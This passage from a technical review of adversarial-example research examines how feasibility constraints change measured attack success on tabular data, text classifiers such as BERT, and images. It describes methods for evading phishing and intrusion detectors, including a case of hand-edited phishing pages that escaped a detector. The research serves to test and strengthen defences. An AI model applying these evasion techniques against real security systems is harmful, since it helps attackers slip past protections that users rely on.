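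Their example comes from network traffic. The remote-login service SSH uses only the TCP protocol, the clock service NTP uses only UDP, and the name-lookup service DNS uses either, so there are four valid pairs. One candidate rule is "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP". All four pairs satisfy it, so the algorithm keeps it, and it correctly excludes SSH over UDP. Another candidate is "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS". The valid pair NTP over UDP violates this rule, so the algorithm deletes it. The remaining rules allow exactly the four valid pairs.

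The number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so in their experiments Sheatsley and colleagues limit each rule to one value per feature. They show that this gives the most permissive rules the method can learn, which suits a worst-case test because it leaves the attacker the most freedom.

In the network example, however, this restriction leaves no rules. Two protocols and three services give six candidate rules with one value per feature, and each fails on at least one valid pair. The checker would therefore accept SSH over UDP. With more features, the method does learn rules, but each one is weak. On phishing data with ten features, a rule lists ten alternatives, and a record breaks it only if it matches none of them. Sheatsley and colleagues learned 1,995 such rules for phishing and 5,330 for NSL-KDD, an old network intrusion dataset they had cut from 41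 features to 11.

The algorithm also needs a short list of values for each feature, so it groups continuous values into ranges. A change within one range can never break a rule, even though most attacks make small changes.

Ben-Tov and colleagues instead use denial constraints, a tool from database research. A denial constraint lists conditions that cannot all hold at once, usually for a pair of records. For example, no two loans may have the same rate and term if one has the larger amount and the smaller instalment. This constraint rules out PGD's loan of 11,000 at 292.14 a month, because a real loan of 10,000 with the same rate and term has an instalment of 332.14.

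The same comparison would also accept a loan of 11,000 with an instalment of 350, although the correct instalment is 365.36. Catching that error requires a closer comparison record, such as a real loan of 10,600 with an instalment of 352.07. How strict the checker is therefore depends on the comparison records as well as the rules. In their main experiments, Ben-Tov and colleagues keep the 5,000 highest-ranked rules and use one comparison record for each.

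### Measuring soundness and completeness

A set of constraints is sound if it accepts only possible records and complete if it accepts every possible record. The table shows Ben-Tov and colleagues' estimates of both properties on data from a bank's marketing campaign, where the model predicts which clients will buy a service. They estimate completeness as the share of real records the constraints accept, and soundness as the share of altered, rule-breaking records the constraints reject.

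| Learned constraints | Number in force | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| 100 denial constraints | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 denial constraints | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 7,000 denial constraints, 500 comparison records each | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The rules from Valiant's algorithm accept almost every real client, but also more than nine in ten of the records that break a known rule. The 3.5 million constraints reject every altered record, along with six out of seven real clients.

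The soundness estimates are uncertain. One of the four known rules for the bank data requires students to be single and at most 35 years old. A married student of 40 is unusual but possible, so a checker can raise its estimated soundness by rejecting records that could describe real people. The altered records also contain randomly chosen values, which may break a rule by a wide margin, so an attack that makes small changes could get past the checker more often than estimated.

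Measured robustness is too low when the feasibility checker accepts invalid records and too high when it rejects valid ones. Rejecting valid records can inflate measured robustness further when a solver repairs the attack's outputs, because the solver then changes records that were already valid, which can reverse the misclassification.

The choice of constraints can change the measured success rate considerably. On the bank data, the feasible success rate of Ben-Tov and colleagues' attack was about 78% with a small, lax set of denial constraints and about 30% with a much larger set of 5,000. Some of that drop is a correction, because the larger set detects many more impossible records. But it also rejects 11.7% of real clients, so some of the drop may come from rejecting valid attacks. The two success rates alone are not enough to determine how much each effect contributes.

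### Repair with a solver

A solver that could change every feature might replace the record with an unrelated valid one. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore let it change only the 20% of features whose current values satisfy the fewest rules, which is two of the ten phishing features. The rest keep the values the attack gave them. The solver, DPLL, tries values for the selected features, backtracks when it reaches a contradiction, and stops when every rule holds.

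DPLL does not query the classifier, so its solution may undo the attack, as repairs did in the two-feature example and on CTU-13. The repair also fails if no values of the two free features satisfy all the rules.

Sheatsley and colleagues also require each feature to stay within the range of values seen for the record's original class, to try to preserve the traffic's malicious behavior. For example, an altered flood of traffic must still send packets at a rate typical of floods. This limit applies during both the attack and the repair, which leaves the solver even fewer values to try.

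### Do constraints make models robust?

Sheatsley and colleagues tested PGD and their own attack, CSP, which changes only the most influential feature at each step. Either attack could move a numerical feature by about a third of its range in 35 steps. Up to 82% of PGD's examples broke the learned constraints, and repairing them restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constrained domains are inherently more robust than unconstrained ones such as images.

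That conclusion is hard to support because they counted every example that was still infeasible after repair as correctly classified. On the phishing data, where the 34% gain occurred, the solver failed on about 40% of PGD's examples. Measured accuracy would therefore be about 40% even if the classifier got every repaired example wrong.

In Ben-Tov and colleagues' summary of the published results, 60.0% of the PGD examples were feasible after repair, and 60.0% were both feasible and misclassified. If these figures are right, the model still misclassified every repaired example, and the restored accuracy came entirely from failed repairs. With fewer PGD steps, however, the solver repaired most examples, and Sheatsley and colleagues report that the model classified many of the repaired ones correctly.

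Counting failed repairs as failed attacks is correct for an attacker who uses this exact method. The resulting measurement is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who has a better solver or is allowed to change a third feature.

CSP's examples were much easier to repair. After ten steps, at most 10% of them broke a constraint, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them. An attack that changes few features leaves most of the original record's valid relations intact.

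Sheatsley and colleagues had first tried enforcing the constraints at every step instead of projecting the finished example. In some cases, the feasible records formed "archipelagos", small, isolated regions that the attack could not leave. They took this as a sign that ordinary attacks make the threat look greater than it is.

The islands may equally be a sign that the search was too narrow. The attacker submits only the final record, so only that record has to be feasible. An attack can therefore still use a feasible adversarial example on a neighbouring island if it lies within the perturbation budget. MOEVA can cross the gaps between islands because it keeps some infeasible candidates during its search.

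Published results also conflict. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), an earlier paper with the same first author, reports misclassification rates above 95% for attacks that obey learned constraints and concludes that the constrained domains it studies are as vulnerable as unconstrained ones. Even an attacker who could change only five randomly chosen features succeeded about half the time.

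*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) concludes that constraints make network traffic models more robust, but it also finds that keeping adversarial examples within valid ranges often makes them more damaging. Both findings can be true because constraints leave fewer adversarial examples to find but can guide an imperfect attack towards better candidates. How much protection constraints give is still an open question, and answering it requires a strong attack.

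### What CaFA changes before the repair

Ben-Tov and colleagues' attack, CaFA, also ends with a solver, but it gives the solver much better records to work on. Its first stage is TabPGD, a version of PGD for tables:

- It scales each numerical step to the feature's range and lets no numerical feature move by more than a thirtieth of that range.
- It keeps whole-number features whole at every step.
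- For each category, it adds up the gradients over all steps so far and switches to the value with the largest total.
- It stops as soon as the model makes a mistake.

The distance limit does not cover categories, so TabPGD, unlike the projection in *FraudBench*, can switch a record from one category to another.

An optional second stage of CaFA reduces the number of changed features. CaFA scores each feature by multiplying the gradient by the change made so far and dividing by the feature's range. The feature with the lowest score contributes least to the attack, so CaFA restores its original value, freezes it, and runs TabPGD again. It can repeat this for up to 30 rounds.

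The solver then handles the relations between features. CaFA lets it change up to half of the features but looks for the smallest number that makes the repair work. CaFA is therefore a hybrid that respects bounds and feature types throughout the search but leaves relations to a repair at the end.

To compare CaFA with the 2021 attacks, Ben-Tov and colleagues tested it with constraints learned by Valiant's algorithm. The table gives feasible success rates for CaFA with the second stage. The Adult dataset contains census records, and the model predicts whether a person's income is above a threshold.

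| Data | PGD, repaired | CaFA before repair | CaFA, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 67.1% | 77.7% | 87.6% |
| Bank marketing | 26.9% | 68.2% | 87.8% |
| Adult | 51.2% | 79.9% | 83.2% |

On the phishing data, the 2021 attacks reached at most 60.0%. CaFA reached 87.6%, and it had passed 60.0% before the solver ran. Even plain PGD reached 67.1% after Ben-Tov and colleagues tuned its settings. The lower rates in 2021 were therefore due at least as much to weak attacks as to the constraints protecting the model.

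The comparison with 2021 is not perfectly controlled, because the two studies used different networks, groupings of continuous values and solver limits. Sheatsley and colleagues had also published no code, and when Ben-Tov and colleagues rebuilt the 2021 version of PGD, it reached 32.4% rather than the published 60.0%.

The 87.6% also does not mean that attackers could rebuild that share of phishing pages to evade the model. Constraints from Valiant's algorithm had a soundness of only 7.9% on the bank data, and if they are similarly lax for phishing, many of the pages counted as feasible could not exist. The result undermines the 2021 study's conclusion under the kind of rules that study chose.

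### Stricter constraints

CaFA's success rates were much lower under the 5,000 denial constraints that Ben-Tov and colleagues used in their main experiments. The table again gives feasible success rates against the same type of neural network.

| Data | PGD, repaired | C-PGD | MOEVA | CaFA before repair | CaFA, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 2.3% | 3.4% | 43.5% | 47.4% | 58.5% |
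| Bank marketing | 14.1% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 16.0% | 27.3% |
| Adult | 8.5% | 25.4% | 20.5% | 20.4% | 32.4% |

CaFA did best on all three datasets, and also beat MOEVA on all three when the target was TabNet. The comparison with the gradient attacks is less fair because Ben-Tov and colleagues gave PGD and C-PGD a budget of 100 and a step size of 1, which let them move records much further from valid data than CaFA could. The gradient attacks might have produced more feasible records with a smaller budget.

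The solver raised CaFA's feasible success rate, the share of records that were both feasible and misclassified, by about 11 or 12 percentage points on each dataset, but most of its repairs undid the attack. On the phishing data, the share of feasible records rose from 49.6% to 93.3%, while the feasible success rate rose only from 47.4% to 58.5%. Assuming the solver left already feasible records unchanged, only about a quarter of the records it repaired still fooled the model.

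Repairs worked better when CaFA skipped its second stage and left more features changed. The same calculation gives the share of repaired records that still fooled the model:

| Data | Without freezing features | With freezing |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 69% | 25% |
| Bank marketing | 40% | 22% |
| Adult | 43% | 29% |

Freezing removes every change the attack doesn't need, so a record may have no margin left when the solver alters something else. Alternatively, freezing may make the easier records feasible by itself and leave only the difficult ones for the solver. Results with and without freezing were similar on the bank and Adult data, but the version without freezing did better on phishing, at 67.0%.

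A weaker form of the 2021 claim therefore still holds. Stricter constraints make successful attacks harder to find, even for CaFA, whose success rate on the bank data fell from 87.8% to 27.3%. But 27.3% is the success rate of one attack whose repairs often fail, so the other 72.7% of records may still be vulnerable.

Mined constraints also do not guarantee valid records, since they miss about a quarter of the known violations in the bank data. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, which uses CaFA for its tabular tests, therefore overstates the attack's reliability when it describes it as ensuring input validity.

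### A test on real phishing pages

Ben-Tov and colleagues also checked whether people could turn CaFA's feature vectors back into working web pages. They calculated the features of 11 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public archive, ran the attack, and tried to edit each page's address and code by hand to match the result.

The edits succeeded for up to 6 of the 11 pages (about 55%). For one page, the attack required one more character in the address (113 instead of 112), one fewer digit, and a function that submits information by email. The researchers put the function in code that never runs. The page looked and worked as before, but the detector no longer flagged it.

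CaFA's outputs were no easier to build when the attack used the mined constraints than when it only changed as few features as possible. The mined constraints missed some subtle relations, such as the rule that the shares of two kinds of link cannot add up to more than 100%. For speed, Ben-Tov and colleagues let each condition compare a feature only with the same feature in another record, so no single condition could express a sum.

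With so few pages, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 23% to 83%. The detector was also the researchers' own network, not a commercial product. Still, the test shows that some of CaFA's outputs correspond to real attacks, which a constraint checker alone cannot establish.

### Repair with a few hand-written rules

Many evaluators use much simpler repairs. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, move each malicious network record $x$ part of the way towards $\mu$, the average of the harmless records:

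$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,\mu .$$

They then apply four rules. Values cannot be negative, packet and byte counts must be whole numbers, retransmitted bytes cannot exceed total bytes, and categories such as the protocol stay fixed.

Two of these rules should never be needed, because mixing a real record with the average of all real records cannot produce a negative value or more retransmitted bytes than total bytes. If every real record satisfies a linear inequality, so do their average and any mixture of a record with that average. Mixing can break relations that involve products or ratios, such as average packet size, and none of the four rules checks these. Atif and Ali acknowledge that their rules do not guarantee traffic that an attacker could really send.

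This attack does not use the classifier, so the repair has no optimised change to undo. The attack is also a weak test of the worst case. XGBoost's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.997 to 0.619 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ but was 0.820 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. An attacker who could query the model would choose the more damaging strength for each record.

### AURORA's scores for one intrusion detector

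Silva and colleagues built AURORA, an open-source tool that runs several attacks on a model and combines the results into a robustness score from 0 to 100. They tested it on one intrusion detector, a CatBoost decision-tree model with 99.74% accuracy. The detector uses only four features, two numeric and two categorical (the protocol and the connection state).

The table shows the share of 1,000 predictions that each attack changed. The repair is the one described earlier, which rounds features that must be whole numbers and keeps the largest value in each category. The last column shows the unrepaired results after applying AURORA's distance penalty.

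| Attack | Unconstrained | Repaired | Unconstrained, after distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% | 0.12% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% | 0.1% |

Repair had a similar effect when the attacks had to make malicious traffic look harmless. Both attacks succeeded on all 737 malicious records before repair. Afterwards, HopSkipJump succeeded on 48.3% and Boundary Attack on 12.2%. Boundary Attack tends to stay close to the classifier's threshold, which may be why fewer of its successes survived repair.

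Even the 42.9% may include impossible traffic. The repair has no rule connecting the protocol to the connection state, so it would accept a UDP connection that ended with a reset, which exists only in TCP. The typical distance for repaired HopSkipJump records was 4.0, the distance AURORA assigns when both categories change.

The penalty depends on distance from the original record. AURORA first sets a threshold:

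$$T = 2C + \sum_j |\text{median}(X_j)| .$$

Here $C$ is the number of categorical features and $X_j$ contains the original values of numerical feature $j$. Each category contributes 2 because a switch changes two of its one-hot values. In this test, the two categories contribute 4 and the numbers only about 0.03. An attack within the threshold keeps its full success rate. If its distance exceeds the threshold by some amount $x$ that is itself larger than $T$, AURORA multiplies the rate by

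$$\frac{T}{20\,(x - T/2)} .$$

Unconstrained HopSkipJump had a distance of 147.22, so $x$ is 143.19 and the multiplier is about 0.0014. Multiplying 81.8% by the multiplier gives the reported 0.12%.

That figure scales down the attack's whole success rate according to one typical distance, without counting how many misclassified records are feasible, so it is not a feasible success rate. An attack with many feasible successes could get a near-zero rate if most of its other outputs were far away. AURORA adds to the distance for invalid categories only once a record is beyond the threshold, so a nearby record that is half TCP and half UDP can go unpenalized.

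AURORA's overall score subtracts the average of three percentages from 100: the success rate of targeted attacks, the share of changed predictions, and the relative loss of accuracy. The worst-case score uses the most damaging attack for each percentage. Silva and colleagues report a worst-case score of 73 ("robust") with the unconstrained attacks and 13 ("not robust") with the constrained set. They warn that someone who tests with unsuitable attacks could wrongly trust the model.

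The constrained set contains the repaired attacks and A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data. A2PM changed 89.2% of predictions. Recalculating the score from the published percentages shows how much A2PM, repair and the distance penalty each contribute to it.

| Attacks included | Worst-case score |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained, with distance penalty (published) | 73 |
| Unconstrained, without distance penalty | 12 |
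| Repaired attacks only | 56 |
| Repaired attacks and A2PM (published) | 13 |

The reassuring score of 73 comes entirely from the distance penalty. Without it, the model would score 12 on the unconstrained attacks, almost the same as its 13 on the constrained set. The penalty also applies to only two of the three percentages. The third, an 81% loss of accuracy, counts in full, although it comes from the same unrealistic records.

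The low score of 13 comes from A2PM. An evaluator who used only repaired attacks would have obtained a score of 56, which AURORA classes as "moderately robust", and missed most of the damage that A2PM caused.

A2PM's advantage over repaired HopSkipJump, 89.2% against 42.9%, could reflect how A2PM was configured as well as the effect of applying constraints during the search. Silva and colleagues specified the categories and combinations that A2PM could change, set the probability of changing them to 0.8, and chose how far numerical values could move. The other attacks ran with default settings apart from the repair rules. A fairer comparison would give HopSkipJump the same information and apply the rules at every step, which Silva and colleagues propose as future work.

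## Experiments with text and images

A program can check a loan record by recalculating the instalment, but no formula shows whether a reworded film review still means the same thing, so the constraint checker for text is either a person or a rough automatic substitute. Even images, which seem easier, must follow file-format rules, and an evaluator who ignores these rules can make an attack look ten times as successful as it is.

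### Four groups of constraints on text

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the constraints on altered text into four groups and illustrates each with a change to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Group | Requirement | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
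| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Most characters stay the same | "summer's" becomes "5umm3r's", with similar damage elsewhere |
| Non-suspicion | Readers do not suspect tampering | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

Overlap works like a perturbation budget. The other three constraints are stricter than the domain constraints on loan records, which exclude only impossible ones. The text constraints also exclude things people do write, such as ungrammatical sentences.

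Which groups matter depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a detector needs correct grammar, but someone sharing a pirated PDF doesn't need to avoid suspicion, because the readers already know the file has been altered.

Evaluators usually require altered text to keep its meaning so that the correct label stays the same, but an edit can preserve the meaning and still change the correct label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning, but it changes the correct label if the task is to distinguish modern English from Shakespeare's.

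### Rejecting candidates during the search

Most of this research uses word-substitution attacks. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. List possible replacements for each word.
2. Decide which words to replace first, usually those that most affect the classifier's prediction.
3. Replace one word.
4. Check the new text against the constraints, and reject the replacement if it fails.
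5. Continue until an accepted text changes the prediction or no replacements remain.

Step 4 filters replacements during the search. Suppose the attack changes "I highly recommend it" to "I highly urge it". If an evaluator filtered only finished outputs, they would discard this text and count the attack as a failure. Filtering during the search rejects only that replacement, so the attack can go on to try "commend" or change another word.

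Rejecting a candidate guides the search less than penalizing it, because a yes-or-no check doesn't show which replacement would be better. Rejection also blocks changes that work only in combination. To turn "this film is dull" into "these films are dull", an attack has to change three words, and each change alone is ungrammatical. Sheatsley and colleagues' search got stuck in the same way because the feasible records lay in isolated regions.

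### Morris and colleagues' experiment

Morris and colleagues tested two attacks that were supposed to preserve meaning and grammar. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a greedy search that replaces the most important words first. GeneticAttack keeps a population of altered texts and recombines them. The main target was BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to tasks such as classifying reviews. Because BERT dates from 2018, the results are now mostly of historical interest.

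People rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each altered text kept the original meaning. Morris and colleagues set the cut-off at an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". BERT then labelled the review negative, which is arguably correct for the altered text.

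According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. People shown a mixture of original and TextFooler sentences correctly identified which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints. The attack measures how close two words are by the cosine similarity of the vectors that represent them, which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They raised the minimum similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between whole passages, and added the grammar checker. They had chosen both thresholds by asking people to rate examples.

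The table gives the results against BERT. SNLI and MNLI test whether one sentence follows from another, and the other datasets contain reviews.

| Data | Meaning rating, original → tightened | Success, original | Success, tightened | Tightened, but without the new word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Movie Review | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
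| SNLI | – | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | – | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

The word threshold accounts for most of the fall in success. Removing the grammar check instead of the threshold raised success by less than two percentage points on every dataset.

This threshold is crude because it treats a pair of words the same way in every sentence. Morris and colleagues chose it by asking whether one word could replace the other "in general". The threshold can therefore reject a replacement that works in a particular review and accept one that doesn't. Some of the fall comes from rejecting invalid attacks, but some may come from rejecting valid ones.

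TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler had also allowed less similar words, with a minimum similarity of 0.5 compared with 0.75, so the published rates couldn't show which search was better. Morris and colleagues settled this by running both searches on 1,000 Movie Review sentences under the same constraints.

| Search | Success, original constraints | Queries | Success, tightened constraints | Queries |
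|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 77 | 10.6% | 27 |
| GeneticAttack's | 95.0% | 3,226 | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search did better both times, so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from enforcing the constraints less strictly. The difference under the tightened constraints is about 14 sentences in 1,000 and could be due to chance.

### People as constraint checkers

Human judgement is a noisy test of feasibility. When ten people rated the same text in Morris and colleagues' study, only about half chose the most common of the five possible answers. Ratings also depend on how the question is worded. People asked whether two texts are "similar" tend to say yes if most of the words match, even when the meaning has changed.

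In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) report a much larger study, in which 378 people judged texts from nine word-substitution attacks on review classifiers. The table shows how often participants gave a text its original label and how often they thought a computer had altered it.

| Texts | Original label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
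| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

TextFooler's texts kept their label almost as often as unaltered ones, but people found most of them suspicious. They would suit an attacker who only needs a review to stay recognisably positive or negative, but not one who must avoid suspicion. BAE, which uses a language model to choose replacement words, often changed the sentiment, so the classifier's new label may often have been correct.

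People labelled 28.1% of the altered texts differently, and Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the attacks changed how people understood those texts. This overstates the effect, because people also mislabelled 11.2% of the unaltered texts.

Automatic grammar checks are a poor substitute for people. The checker that Morris and colleagues used found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people reported that the attacks had added errors to 40.6%. Chiang and Lee found that the checker misses most wrong verb forms. Morris and colleagues' report of zero new errors after tightening the constraints therefore means only that the texts passed the checker.

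People were less suspicious of altered texts that had apparent grammatical errors. They judged 44.6% of these to be computer-altered, compared with 73.0% of the altered texts without apparent errors. Perhaps they took mistakes as a sign of a human writer.

Many invalid texts come from poor lists of replacements. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 word replacements made by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from a dictionary database. Only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% were synonyms for another of its senses, such as "urge" replacing "recommend" in a film review.

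Even a narrow check can catch bad replacements. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of text attacks, includes one that changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic". Its human evaluation checks only whether the text keeps its original label, which is easier than preserving the full meaning. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) estimates a "real" success rate by counting only the successful outputs that people think keep the original meaning. Because this filtering happens after the attack, a low rate is inconclusive about the model's robustness.

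### Robust models or a poor search?

Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Their comparison of search methods supports this, because the genetic search found hardly any more adversarial examples than the greedy search despite using more than 160 times as many queries. The greedy search was therefore probably not the main obstacle to finding more examples.

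With the tightened constraints, the greedy search averaged only 27 queries, probably because few replacements passed the checks. The low success rate therefore measures BERT's robustness only to a small set of single-word changes. Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would handle careful paraphrases, which current language models can write easily.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimate that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed changed the meaning of the text, and argue that BERT is much more robust than attack research suggests. The estimate is a strong criticism of the attacks, but it doesn't establish that BERT is this robust, because a better attack might find valid examples for the same texts. They also reduced success rates to below 5%, but only by adding a processing step that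 works as a defence.

Valid adversarial texts do exist. Under the tightened constraints, Morris and colleagues' attack made BERT classify a negative review as positive by changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films". In *SemAttack* (2022), people correctly labelled 93.9% of a sample of 50 altered Yelp reviews, while BERT misclassified all of them. The sample is small, and a change can preserve a review's label without preserving its meaning.

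People can also find such attacks by hand. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants changed the classifier's answer in about half of cases, using 10.9 queries on average. Their texts were about as natural and grammatical as those from automatic attacks, so many might fail a strict test. But the small number of queries suggests that automatic searches missed some easy attacks.

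### Images: the range of pixel values

Images have constraints, although researchers often treat them as a domain without any. In an ordinary colour image file, each pixel has red, green and blue values that must be whole numbers from 0 to 255. Attacks usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1 and treat them as continuous.

Attacks on images generally keep pixel values within the valid range, but enforcing this limit carelessly can weaken an attack. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) study budgets in $L_1$ distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. Earlier attacks first projected an image onto the $L_1$ budget, then clipped its values to the valid range.

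Suppose two values start at 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.4, and a gradient step proposes 1.9 and 0.9.

| Method | Final values | Budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the budget, then clip to the range | 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Enforce both together | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.4 |

The two-step method gives the whole budget to the first value, which has room to rise by only 0.1. Clipping then discards the rest of the budget. Both results are feasible, so a constraint checker would not reveal the problem. Croce and Hein prove that the two-step method never uses more of the budget than the exact projection and often uses less. The exact projection takes about the same time to compute.

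The problem is most serious for $L_1$ because its budgets are large. With a typical budget of 12, the steepest step without the range constraint would change one value by 12, but no value can change by more than 1. With the constraint, the steepest step changes about 25 values on average.

Croce and Hein used their attack to retest published defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Robust accuracy fell from a reported 54.0% to 46.8% for one model and from 55.0% to 51.9% for another. The new attack also adjusts its step sizes and combines several searches, so these drops don't isolate the effect of the projection. In a separate comparison, the exact projection improved almost every attack they tried, including the older ones.

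One version of their attack searches first with three times the allowed budget, then with twice the allowed budget, and finally with the allowed budget itself. Like MOEVA, it passes through forbidden inputs to find better allowed ones.

### Images: whole numbers

Requiring pixel values to be whole numbers can weaken attacks more. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, noted that rounding matters when an attack makes very small changes. Its remedy was to round the finished image and, if necessary, adjust one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again.

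Many later researchers ignored the issue. *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) looked at 25 papers on adversarial attacks from 2019 computer vision conferences and found that the attacks in 88% of them did not produce valid images.

The original values are whole numbers, so rounding the altered image is the same as rounding the changes. Rounding therefore restores the original image if an attack moves every value by 0.4, but increases the changes to 1 if the attack moves every value by 0.6.

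In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019), Bu, Duan and colleagues measured the effect on 20 published tools by converting their outputs back into ordinary images. The table shows some of the results.

| Attack | Success before conversion | Success after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
| GenAttack | 100% | 91% |
| NES-PGD | 100% | 53% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 28% |
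| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 10% |

Fourteen of the tools lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half. The tools ran on different networks and datasets, so the table does not rank the attacks. BIM lost nothing because it moves in whole-number steps. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change, such as DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, did much worse. Boundary Attack also lost most of its successes, as it did when Silva and colleagues repaired network records.

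Bonnet and colleagues show that a better repair can save most of these attacks. For each pixel value $j$, let $u_j$ be the change before rounding and $q_j$ the adjustment that makes it whole. The program rounds up or down, whichever minimises

$$(u_j+q_j)^2 + \lambda\, g_j q_j .$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original. In the second, $g_j$ is the slope of the true class's lead over the wrong class, so the program favors adjustments that reduce that lead. It then searches for the smallest weight $\lambda$ that produces an image that still fools the classifier. This search took at most 18 extra queries per image.

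Rounding to the nearest whole number ruined the attacks on a standard network, while using the gradient to choose the direction of rounding almost restored their original performance. *DMS* (2024) also uses the gradient this way, and adds a second step for images on which the attack still fails.

Larger changes don't always protect an attack from rounding. Bonnet and colleagues also show four examples against a network trained to resist attacks, where the typical change was 7 to 12 levels on the 0–255 scale. Ordinary rounding moved each value by at most half a level but still undid three of them, probably because the attacks had stopped just past the classifier's threshold. Guided rounding produced four working images with slightly smaller changes.

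They also compared three ways of using rounding with the DDN attack. Guided rounding at every step did best. Guided rounding once at the end did better than ordinary rounding at every step, which shows, as in the two-feature example, that a good repair at the end can beat a crude one at every step.

A follow-up, *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020), applies the idea of avoiding suspicion to images by choosing the rounding so that programs that look for hidden messages are less likely to detect the changes.

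Whether rounding matters also depends on how the attacker delivers the image. A 2017 competition let participants feed decimal pixel values directly into the model, but someone who uploads a photograph to a website has to use an ordinary image file. Bonnet and colleagues point out that checking whether pixel values are whole numbers would block most published attacks.

### How far away is the nearest feasible input?

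Feasible images are close together, but whether a repair is harmless depends on its size relative to the budget. The table compares images with the loan that PGD altered earlier.

| Altered value | Correction needed | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel value, common budget | At most 0.5 levels | 8 levels |
| Pixel value, very small budget | Up to 0.4 levels | 0.4 levels |
| Loan instalment | 73.22 | 40 |

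With the common budget of 8 levels, each pixel value can usually be any of 17 whole numbers, and rounding changes it by at most a sixteenth of the budget. With a budget of 0.4 levels, the only feasible image is the original. In the loan example, correcting the instalment has an even larger effect, moving it by almost twice the budget.

An attack on text cannot round an invalid sentence to a valid one, as an attack on images can with pixel values. It has to reject the sentence and try another, so it can succeed only if its list of replacements contains a valid change that fools the classifier.

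## How the choice changes conclusions about defences

Evaluators often attack a model to test a defence. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The examples usually come from PGD or another unconstrained attack, since they are fast to generate this way and need no list of constraints. A lender who does this trains its model to predict that a loan of 11,000 at 292.14 a month will default, although no such loan exists. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this training also protects the model against attacks that use loans that do exist.

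### What impossible examples can teach

Adversarial training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

where $S$ is the set of perturbations allowed in training. If $S$ contains everything within the perturbation budget, it also contains every feasible perturbation. A model that is correct on all of $S$ is therefore correct on all feasible inputs, and the infeasible examples can only cost it some accuracy.

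Real training falls short of this ideal because it uses only the examples an attack finds. In the earlier two-feature example, the score was $2x_1 - x_2$, the label flipped at 0.8, and only inputs with $x_1 = x_2$ were feasible. PGD found the infeasible point $(1,-1)$. Suppose training on that point changes the score to $x_1 + x_2$. The model now classifies $(1,-1)$ correctly, with a score of 0, but the feasible point $(1,1)$ has a score of 2 and is still misclassified.

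A second round of PGD against the new model would find $(1,1)$, because both gradients now point upwards. Developers who generate adversarial examples once and retrain on them would miss it, while those who keep attacking the model as it learns have a better chance of finding it.

### Text, botnets and malware

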